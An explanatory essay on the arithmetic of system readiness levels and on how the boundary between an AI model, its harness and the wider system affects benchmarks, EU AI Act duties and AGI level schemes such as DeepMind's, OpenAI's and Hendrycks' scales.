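This happens because the new link brings in the first technology's TRL of 9 at full value, so the third technology's score becomes the average of 0.67, 0.52 and 1.00. Nobody has improved the third technology, and the engineers have one more connection to maintain. Kujawski concludes that these scores do not credibly represent a technology and its links, because they also depend on the TRLs of other technologies. Technology 11 in the naval example has the opposite problem, since its neighbours lower its score.

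This result makes the score hard to act on, because a team may be able to raise its own score by connecting its technology to a mature one, even if the system does not need the link. One could still defend the result by saying that a technology connected to a mature one is in a better position than one that is not.

### The comparison with school grades

The Stevens group knew that it was doing arithmetic on ordinal ratings. Sauser and colleagues compare the SRL to a student's grade point average, which also turns ordered grades into numbers and averages them. They accept that the SRLs of different systems should not be compared, just as it is hard to compare a student with a 3.2 in physics to one with a 3.8 in biology. They recommend using the SRL to follow a single system over time.

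Kujawski has three replies:

- Good grades can make up for a bad one, but a programme should not go ahead with an immature critical technology because the others did well.
- Schools average grades and do not multiply them by each other, whereas the SRL multiplies TRLs by IRLs.
- Technologies are not like school subjects. Taking a sensor from TRL 5 to 7 may need a completely different amount of work from taking a power system from 5 to 7.

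The first reply matters most to a manager, because a single bad link can stop a whole system from working. The third applies to TRLs in general, including the simple averages people made before the SRL existed.

The group's advice also conflicts with the limit it accepted. In the same 2009 paper, Sauser and colleagues propose using the SRL to evaluate alternative technologies and architectures. Two architectures have different parts or different connections, so they count as different systems in the formula. Kujawski's added link shows that changing the architecture can change the score without any part becoming more mature.

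Kujawski sent the slides to Brian Sauser before the 2010 conference. Sauser replied by email that the group could present counter-arguments, and that the SRL "as a managerial tool has been working well" for all its customers. He offered to put Kujawski in touch with some of them but, according to Kujawski, never supplied the contact details.

Satisfied customers are some evidence that the method helps people organise a review, but not that a system at 0.76 is less likely to run late than one at 0.70. Sauser and colleagues wrote in 2009 that such metrics were being developed faster than they were being validated in the field. In a 2012 report, Sauser listed trials with the Army, the Navy, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman and described the method as promising, but acknowledged that it had not made the assessments less subjective. Sauser's remedy was to tie each rating to standard design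 documents, and the group built a calculator that takes the TRLs and IRLs from engineers' models of the system.

### A table or the lowest ratings

Kujawski offers two simpler ways to summarise a system. One is a table that counts how many technologies and links are at each level. For the three-technology system it looks like this, leaving out the empty levels:

| Level | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
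| Technologies | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Links | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The other gives the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL as a pair, here (6, 1). Kujawski calls this the "min-min principle". It extends NASA's practice of rating a system by its least mature element, but keeps technologies and links apart so people can see where the problem is. Neither summary needs arithmetic beyond counting. Renumbering the levels cannot change which rating is lowest, so the pair also avoids the reversal between systems A and B.

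A weakness of the lowest-rating rule is that it can hide progress. The naval system would keep its rating of (6, 5) even if engineers improved everything except one technology at level 6 and one link at level 5. Sauser and colleagues reject a similar idea, that a system is only as good as its lowest-scoring technology, because it ignores the technologies that are developing faster. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to launch, but it does matter to someone deciding where to spend next year's budget. The table is more useful for the budget decision because it shows all the ratings.

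Neither summary estimates how long the remaining work will take or what it will cost. Kujawski accepts in a 2013 article that such qualitative models have limited usefulness, and recommends a quantitative analysis of technical, cost and schedule risks instead. That analysis would answer the questions managers care about most, but it requires estimates that are much harder to make than a readiness rating, especially early in a project.

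### Attempts to repair the formula

Several later versions keep the single number but calculate it differently. Members of the Stevens group worked on one of the earliest, presented in *A probabilistic approach to system maturity assessment* (Tan, Ramirez-Marquez and Sauser, 2011). The paper estimates maturity using probabilities, to account for human subjectivity and for how much confidence assessors could have in their data. This deals with uncertainty in the ratings but not with the uneven steps between levels.

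In *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013) set out four properties that an SRL formula should have and found that tropical algebra meets them. The form of this algebra that researchers have used for the SRL replaces addition with taking the smaller number, and multiplication with ordinary addition. For 3 and 5, the first operation gives 3 and the second gives 8. Taking the smaller number is safe on ordinal ratings, but adding levels still treats the steps between them as equal. McConkie and colleagues left open whether a practical SRL model could use tropical algebra.

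A later model replaced addition with the lowest rating at every stage. This is close to Kujawski's rule, but the model no longer distinguishes a weak technology from a weak link. A 2018 version went back to averages and gave more weight to technologies with more incoming connections, because its designers thought a single low rating should not decide the whole system's score. Kujawski and the Stevens group had disagreed on the same point.

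The offshore oil and gas industry has its own version for subsea equipment, with levels from 0 to 7. For each component, engineers multiply the TRL by the average IRL of its links. They average these products within each subsystem and take the square root, so that a subsystem with every rating at 5 also scores 5. To get the system score, they take the root mean square of the subsystem scores, which is the square root of the average of their squares. In one worked example the system scores 4.57, and engineers are told to examine any component with a rating below that. A root mean square is never lower than an ordinary average, so it gives slightly more weight to the more mature subsystems. The practical justification for doing arithmetic on ordinal levels is that the results are reasonable as long as all the parts are at about the same level. That condition fails when one part is far behind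 the others, which is when engineers most need a warning.

### The Air Force version

Ross (2016), in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense*, proposed a version for the Air Force Research Laboratory that responds to some of these complaints. Ross thought the original scores gave little guidance to the people developing a component, and that a value such as 0.6 had no clear meaning. Citing Kujawski, Ross also required that an SRL never be higher than the corresponding TRL.

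In this version, a technology's score is its TRL multiplied by the average rating of its links and by its manufacturing readiness level, which rates from 1 to 10 how far industry has proven that it can make the technology. Before multiplying, engineers divide the link and manufacturing ratings by the levels the project should have reached by its current stage, so a link that is on schedule counts as 1 and leaves the TRL unchanged. The score no longer depends on the neighbours' TRLs.

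Ross gives an example with three technologies, all at level 7 for technology and manufacturing. Two of the links between them are also at 7, but the link between the second and third is at 4. With 7 as the expected level, the first technology keeps its score of 7 and the other two fall to 5.5, so the system scores 6. A manager who compares this with the average TRL of 7 can see that something other than the technologies is lagging, and can use the individual scores to trace the problem to the link between the second and third.

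The formula does not always meet Ross's requirement. In a longer example about a high-energy laser, the electrical management system is at TRL 3 but scores 3.43 because its links are ahead of schedule. Ross suggests capping the adjusted link and manufacturing ratings at 1, which would prevent this. The method would still multiply and average ordinal ratings. Ross accepts that any single number for a complex system loses information and can be misleading.

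### Current use in spacecraft design

Engineers were still working with the original formula in 2025. *The TRA Tool* (Popovich, 2025), a presentation by a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, describes software that finds the technologies and connections in a computer model of a design and calculates the SRL from their ratings. The tool also projects future SRLs if engineers enter the dates when they expect each rating to improve. Popovich's sample projections rise sharply when teams start assembling and testing the system, because TRLs can then go from 6 to 8 and IRLs from 4 to 8.

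Popovich also lists nine written SRL levels that the Stevens group published in 2011, and notes that the "definitions don't always match the math". For example, if two connected technologies and the link between them are all at level 6, the formula gives 0.56, or 5 on a nine-level scale. For four technologies that all connect to each other, with every rating still 6, it gives 4.5. The written definition of SRL 6 requires engineers to have validated that the components can be integrated, and both systems might well meet it. The second scores lower only because it has more links, each of which contributes 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.44.

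Popovich considers both the lowest TRL and the average TRL too simple for a complex system, but the tool reports them. It names the technologies at the lowest level and gives the average, the score of each component and the composite SRL.

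## Where a model ends and a system begins

To calculate a system readiness level, engineers first draw a diagram of the parts and their connections. An AI product is harder to draw because people disagree about which pieces belong to the model. Everyone includes the trained network, and hardly anyone includes the customer's own files, but a web search that the developer runs on its servers could be counted as part of the model or as separate from it.

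In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from academic papers, laws and standards. They found 83 for AI systems and related terms but only 43 for AI models, and many of the 43 describe a model only as part of a system.

### One request to a coding agent

An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal in several steps and takes the results of its actions into account. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and includes checking and limiting what the model does among the harness's jobs.

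Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the code:

1. The harness assembles the prompt from descriptions of the tools, instructions written for the particular model, rules about which folders it may change, and the user's request.
2. The harness sends this material to OpenAI's server. The server adds a system message, puts the opening items in order and converts the text into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that the model works with.
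3. The model produces new tokens, which the server converts back into text. They include some reasoning and a request to run a command that displays the README.
4. The harness reads the request and runs the command on the user's computer. So far the model has only produced text.
5. The harness adds the request and the command's output to the prompt and sends the longer version to the server. The model can now write a request to change the file.
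6. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool request. The harness shows the message to the user and stops.

One user request can lead to hundreds of tool requests, and each one lengthens the prompt. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If the shorter version leaves out the reason for an earlier decision, the model may undo that decision. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model retains nothing between steps except what the harness puts back into its prompt.

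### Why every score needs a harness

A file of weights needs other software to answer even a quiz question. That software converts the question into tokens, runs the network, selects each new token, determines when to stop and finds the answer in the resulting text. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the selection of tokens, so the answer can change while the weights stay the same. The tester must also decide whether "probably B" counts as B. Even a "bare model" therefore has a harness, and testers can disagree about how small it can be.

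Zhang and colleagues built what they called a minimal harness for a coding test. It still described the tools to the model and ran commands in an isolated environment, but it did not shorten the history, retry failed tool requests or check the model's work. It also limited the model to 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each, so a model that would have fixed the bug on step 51 failed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, and report that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. They consider the objection that separating a model from its harness is artificial because customers always use them together. They accept that this describes products, but reply that anyone comparing models needs to know how much the harness contributed. Testers can use the same harness for every model, although the resulting ranking may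 hold only for that harness.

### Four places to draw the line

Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained parameters and their architecture, which is the exact specification of the calculations that use those parameters. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects them. Under these definitions, the prompt, the temperature and any document database are outside the model, while adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights attached to a network, are part of it.

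Anyone who has the files can apply this test, but it is awkward to apply to safety filters. A filter made of hand-written rules is clearly outside the model, but Sun and colleagues allow that a trained filter may count as part of one. They also treat trained parts as one model when the parts produce a single result together and cannot produce it separately. This suggests that a filter that can classify text by itself is a second model in the same system.

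One definition of the model is whatever the developer sells through its interface. Outsiders can usually test a closed model only in this form, because the developer keeps the weights secret and its server adds components that customers cannot remove. But under this definition, the line between model and system moves whenever the packaging changes. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers safety filtering in the product. If a network's weights are freely available, two companies could sell it with different filters and search tools, and this definition would count the two products as different models.

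Someone interested in general intelligence might credit a model with the work of general tools but not of tools built for one task. A tool that runs commands is useful for thousands of jobs, while a program that lists the legal moves in one board game helps only with that game. However, generality is a matter of degree, and a harness may contain only general tools and still owe its success to months of adjustment on one benchmark. This test would also credit a model with a calculator's arithmetic.

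**What a human supplied for this case.** Under this test, everything that runs without human help, including the harness, counts as the AI's contribution. The test is useful for assigning credit and for judging how much work a product can take over. Applying it requires a record of every human hint and decision, which developers may not publish. It also leaves out earlier human help, such as writing much of the training data and designing the tools.

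### Where the tests disagree

The table below shows whether a component counts as part of the model under each test. For the last test, "yes" means nobody has to supply anything for the particular case.

| Component | In the weights | Sold through the interface | General | No human help for this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning before an answer | Yes, as a trained ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
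| Search on the developer's server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning kept between calls | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The harness a model was trained with | No | If sold with the model | Depends on the harness | Yes |
| A router that picks among models | No | If sold under one name | Yes | Yes |

**Long reasoning** is the easiest case to classify as part of the model. Many models write pages of working before they answer, without an outside tool. The text is temporary, but the ability to produce useful working comes from training. Someone still has to limit its length, so two testers can get different scores from the same model if one allows ten times as many tokens.

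The tests differ more sharply on **search on the server**. Codex can use a web search that OpenAI provides through its interface, separately from the tools on the user's computer. To a customer, a fact the model found online may look the same as one it learned in training. The difference matters in an exam because the search may find a page that contains the answers.

Preserving a model's hidden reasoning between calls depends on both the server and the client software. When the model requests a tool, OpenAI's server returns the reasoning behind the request in encrypted form. Codex, the client, sends it back with the tool's output, and the server decrypts it for the next call. If a tester's harness discards the encrypted text, the model has to continue without its earlier reasoning. This difference was central to a 2026 dispute over scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

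**Training a model with its harness** makes the weights alone a poorer guide to what the model can do. Guo and colleagues describe a trend towards training planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights, and towards updating the model and harness together. A model that learned to edit files with one tool may do badly with another, much as inertial units that had worked well in Ariane 4 failed in Ariane 5. The weights test still identifies the model, but a tester who removes the familiar tools may also prevent the model from using some of what it learned.

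**A router** sends each request to one of several models, perhaps a cheap one for easy questions and an expensive one for hard ones. It resembles a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its sections for each token. Sun and colleagues count a mixture of experts as one model because its sections are not designed to work separately. By the same reasoning, a router and its models form a system, because each model can answer alone. If a company sells them under one name, customers see a single score, which could change when the company adjusts the router, even if no model has changed.

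### The Navier–Stokes agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours.

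The company's own account, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes a less uniform effort. The 88 hours began when staff launched the first agents, which they had spread over several famous problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their groups. During the run, OpenAI's staff:

- gave different groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof;
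- decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours;
- moved agents over from other problems and put the solution to the related problem in their prompts;
- used Codex to combine the most useful ideas from each group, and guided the successful group with the results;
- switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

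The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or around 13 million tokens each if there were 10,000 agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verify it.

Under the weights test, no single model gets the credit, because the agents changed versions during the run and GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version. The interface test excludes the whole arrangement because, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents' model was not available to the public. OpenAI said its own cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

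Most of the harness belongs with the model under the generality test, because OpenAI used the same tools and groups on several problems, but the prompts containing the earlier solution were specific to this problem.

The human contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI credits the proof to its AI system, but its staff chose where to focus and which ideas to pass on. The approach of applying a smooth outside force also came from people, and Live Science traces it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

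Tristan Buckmaster had used Codex while working on a related problem, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts from that work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before its release. The human-help test would miss ideas that reached a model through training, because they would not appear in any record of help during the run.

OpenAI did not report how far one agent got without the others or without guidance from staff. This limits what the result shows about the model, but it does not make the proof less valid.

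### How EU law draws the line

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that supply models have different duties from companies that supply systems. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, models are essential components of systems but become systems only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". The European Commission says in its published answers about the Act that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

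Adding a chat window can be enough to make a language model a system, even if the model has no tools or memory. But recital 97 also lists application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program uses another, among the ways to put a model on the market. A company that sells access through an API can therefore still be selling a model. Sun and colleagues would count the interface as part of the system and describe the product as a bundle that contains a model.

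They argue that bundling should not free a company from its duties as a model supplier. Similarly, under the Act, a company that builds its own model into its own system and sells the system counts as having put the model on the market too (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*).

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model in general, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out. A general-purpose model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fit into a variety of systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a simpler indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the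 model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Both thresholds depend on training, so they would be the same for any harness.

The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that it is hard to say where one model stops and the next begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its main training run, and any later development by the same company is part of the same model. Under this approach, the two versions that OpenAI used during the Navier–Stokes run would count as one model, although their weights differ.

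Some features of the surrounding system still affect how the Commission classifies a model. If a company wants to show that its model lacks the capabilities behind a systemic risk, the Commission strongly advises it to report the tools it expects the model to use. Officials may then consider what those tools would add to the model's abilities, but the company cannot escape the classification by pointing to safeguards such as filters.

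The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has changed parts of the Act since 27 July 2026 to simplify it and reduce overlaps with other rules (Mayer Brown, 2026). Model suppliers still have separate duties, which the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

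Sun and colleagues describe two cases that show why the line between a model and a system can matter. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the supplier of the underlying model because components they had added around the model had elicited the obscene output. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then allowed it back after OpenAI told users more about how it handled their data. Those changes applied to the service, but the personal data may already have shaped the model's weights.

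## What AGI level schemes actually rate

The AI Act gives suppliers of models and suppliers of systems different duties, so its drafters had to distinguish between them. AGI level schemes can be written without this distinction, and some use both "model" and "system" for what they rate. Finding out whether a scheme rates bare models therefore requires checking its examples and its treatment of tools and memory as well as its definitions.

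### Performance and generality

Google DeepMind introduced the best-known scheme, "Levels of AGI", in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the conference version, *Position*, in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The scheme rates an AI on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. Narrow AI handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general AI handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

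| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
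| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the relevant skill. An AI's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To reach level 3, the AI would have to write better than about nine in ten of them.

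A general AI's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models at level 1 overall because they judged that the models wrote short essays and simple code at level 2 but did most other tasks, including mathematics, at level 1. The 2025 revision renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings, so the table does not cover the AI of 2026.

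Under this rule, a few excellent results cannot raise the level the way they would raise an average. But Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks, and say only that an AI would probably have to pass "a very high percentage" of them. An AI could therefore reach a level while failing at something that many other tasks depend on, much as a system can have a high system readiness level (SRL) despite one bad link.

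### Models and systems in the same table

Morris and colleagues propose a way to classify "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) models and their precursors" and offer "a common language to compare models". They define performance as the depth of "an AI system's capabilities", and their table's caption refers to "classifying systems on the path to AGI". They recommend that developers report the ratings in model cards.

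The examples are just as mixed. Llama 2 is a set of weights that Meta published, so it comes closest to a bare model. ChatGPT, in the same cell, is a product built around a model. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had special chips and a search program but no neural network. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a program that searched through possible moves. People do the work on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, so it counts as general but stays at level 0.

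Most of these examples are systems, which fits the first of the scheme's six principles, "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". Morris and colleagues want to rate what an AI can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. This principle gives no reason to rate AlphaGo's networks without its search program, or a language model without its calculator.

The loose wording did little harm with Deep Blue, because there was one machine and people knew roughly what was in it. But anyone can download Llama 2's weights and run them in a harness, so a statement that Llama 2 is at level 1 doesn't specify which harness the tester used.

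### Potential, deployment and DALL-E 2

The fourth principle is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Morris and colleagues would call a system an AGI once it demonstrates that it can do the required tasks well enough, even if nobody has released it. They reject definitions that depend on how much human labour an AI has replaced, because laws, public opposition or safety concerns could keep an AI out of workplaces without making it less capable. The principle also lets researchers test dangerous abilities in an isolated environment.

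Levels of AGI has no equivalent of TRL 9, which requires use on a real mission, so an AI could reach level 5 entirely in the laboratory.

The principle rules out requiring a system to be put on the market, but it does not limit ratings to bare models. A laboratory can give an AI a full harness, with tools and memory, and test it without releasing it to anyone.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a system that reaches a level in tests may perform below it in use. Their example is DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program from 2022 that turns written descriptions into pictures. They rate it level 3, "Expert", because its images are better than most people could draw, but not level 4, because it sometimes draws hands with the wrong number of fingers or produces illegible text.

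"Levels of AGI" suggests that DALL-E 2 may be only "Competent" (level 2) in practice, because most users find it too hard to write prompts that bring out its best work. The paper cites user studies and the existence of PromptBase, a marketplace where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts. Beginners and experts use the same weights, so the difference in their results comes from elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, which here depends mostly on the user.

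DALL-E 2's level 3 rating is rather generous. Under the scheme's own rule, it should outperform 90 per cent of adults who can draw. Being better than "most people" is a much lower bar, since many people hardly draw at all. Morris and colleagues describe their placements as approximate, and this one is an informed guess rather than a measurement.

"Levels of AGI" concludes from the DALL-E 2 example that benchmarks should approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance". This is hard to reconcile with the fourth principle unless "deployment" has two meanings. An AI need not be on sale to be rated, but testers can still copy the conditions of ordinary use, for instance by recruiting ordinary users and giving them the normal interface. However, the table lists DALL-E 2 at level 3 and no other level, so its published rating records potential.

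### Tools and autonomy

Morris and colleagues leave open whether a benchmark that compares AI with people should allow tools "as an aid to human performance". They suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would prefer to compare it with a person driving a car that has modern safety technology.

They set no corresponding rule for the AI's tools, although the level can depend on which tools the AI and the people it is compared with may use. On an arithmetic test, an AI with a calculator might beat 99 per cent of people who work in their heads but only half of those who also have calculators. The same answers would then put it at level 4 in the first comparison and level 2 in the second.

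The scheme treats learning new skills as a prerequisite for generality. Morris and colleagues also do not specify how long a new skill must last. A model can pick up a skill from examples in its prompt, but it loses the skill when the conversation ends unless a harness saves information for later conversations.

A separate scale for autonomy has six levels that describe the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. When an AI is a tool, a person controls the whole task and hands over minor parts of it. An agent works fully autonomously. Better capabilities "unlock" the higher levels, but Morris and colleagues write that designers and users need not choose the most autonomy that "the underlying model" could support. For example, a company could use a general AI at performance level 3 purely as a consultant.

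This second scale covers much of what distinguishes a deployed system, such as its interface and the decisions left to people. Like the integration readiness levels (IRLs) that supplement TRLs, it rates a connection separately, in this case the one between AI and user. It has no separate rating for the connection between a model and its tools.

### OpenAI's stages

OpenAI put autonomy and ability on the same ladder. In July 2024 the company showed its staff five levels of progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

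1. Chatbots: "AI with conversational language"
2. Reasoners: "human-level problem-solving"
3. Agents: "systems that can take actions"
4. Innovators: "AI that can aid in invention"
5. Organizations: "AI that can do the work of an organization"

OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and thought it was approaching level 2, according to PYMNTS. Two weeks after the staff meeting, it posted that the levels were "a work in progress", as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024).

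Higher levels apply to larger systems. A bare model could reach level 1 or 2. Quartz reported that level 2 meant solving problems as well as a person with a doctorate "but no access to tools". The phrase describes the person, but the comparison would be uneven if only the AI had tools.

Quartz reported that a level 3 AI acts on a user's behalf for several days. A model needs a harness to do this, and over several days the harness would also have to store information that no longer fits in the context window. Level 5 suggests many agents with different jobs, although a single agent that did everything would also fit the definition.

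Level 2 describes a skill, while level 3 describes how a system is set up, so an AI could meet level 3 before level 2. A weak model in a harness that lets it book restaurant tables is a system that can take actions, even if it cannot solve problems at a human level. A developer could also move a model from level 2 to level 3 by writing software around it, without changing the weights. OpenAI may have had stricter requirements in mind, but the short definitions do not include them.

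Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* where AGI was on the scale. OpenAI had defined AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and none of the five levels exactly matches that definition. The definition does at least refer to a system, which must be able to work without much help.

### Aids that hide a missing ability

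A tool can make an AI more useful while hiding something the AI cannot do, which is a central concern of *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as "an AI" whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It gives a score from 0 to 100 per cent instead of a level, with up to ten points for each of ten abilities. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

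Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. One sample question asks the AI to recall a grocery list. A developer could help the model answer correctly by keeping the whole conversation history in the prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. They argue that it is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

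Hendrycks and colleagues give search as their other example. A model that misremembers facts can improve its answers by looking them up. They say this hides the fact that the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory of its own experiences. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for general ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

Hendrycks and colleagues would accept some additions to the model. They suggest that a long-term memory might be a module, such as an adapter, that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Sun and colleagues also count adapters as part of the model, so the two groups define its boundary similarly. By that standard, Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme comes closer than the others to rating a model by itself.

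Their tests were less strict. The table of scores has a column headed "Model", but they ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT chooses between a quick model and a slower one that reasons at length. Eight of the 57 points were for recognising speech, speaking and producing images. OpenAI sold GPT-5 to programmers as a model that took in text and images and returned text, so those points probably reflect other models inside ChatGPT.

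*A Definition of AGI* also does not specify whether performing well in response to prompts is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes. An AI might pass every test when someone sets the task but be unable to decide what to do next during a long project.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but they add up its ten scores to get the total. They acknowledge that an AI could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. Kujawski preferred a table of readiness levels to a single SRL for the same reason.

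### DeepMind's move to whole systems

Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, who co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, also worked on a framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI by a profile of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would calculate what share of people the AI outperforms. They would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a less select group than the "skilled adults" in *Levels of AGI*.

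Burnell and colleagues now think it best to evaluate "the system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules", whereas testers used to concentrate on a "specific model checkpoint", a saved version of the weights. They reason that developers often do not disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be hard to separate, and that a result for the model alone would be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain has modules too.

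They acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It also makes some tests harder to interpret. If an AI can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory of historical events. They write that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures how well people and AIs search.

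Burnell and colleagues assess memory only by how well the system keeps track of information over time, regardless of the mechanism. A harness that saved the grocery list in a file and retrieved it the next day would seem to pass. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion. The same product could therefore get very different memory results under the two frameworks, even if the testers agreed on everything it did.

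The word "built-in" presumably covers a web search that the developer supplies, but it is less clear whether it covers a harness written by a customer. Burnell and colleagues mention that modern systems may call other AI systems, but do not say whether those count as built-in. They also treat their framework as separate from deployment-specific tests, which a company should still run on its own work before relying on the system.

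### Agents and groups of agents

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* avoids the words "model" and "system" in its basic definitions and rates an "agent". Under the scheme in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), testers group their tests into families, which may include memory and tool use. The agent's score for a family is its lowest score on any set of tests in that family:

F(agent, family) = the minimum of F(agent, test set) over all test sets in the family

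To reach a level, an agent must meet that level's threshold in every family. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, and an agent scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two sets of memory tests. Its memory score is the lower of the two, 0.4, so it misses the level however well it reasons. This is close to Kujawski's proposal to report the lowest ratings. The scheme also fixes the resources available during the tests, so an agent cannot improve its score by using more resources than other agents.

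Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a simpler scale that goes from "minimal AGI" to "full AGI" to artificial superintelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as "an artificial agent" that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. An agent must be able to act, so minimal AGI seems to require more than a bare model, but the definition does not specify which tools it may have.

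Legg is also a director of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 to publish essays about AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), which the institute published later that month, suggests instead that AGI may arrive "through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". In that case, testing each model separately could fail to detect AGI in the group.

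Groups of agents are also hard to rate on the existing scales. The thousands of agents that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof easily meet the company's description of level 4, "AI that can aid in invention", but it is unknown whether one of them would meet it alone. The proof therefore supports a rating for the whole system more clearly than a rating for the model.

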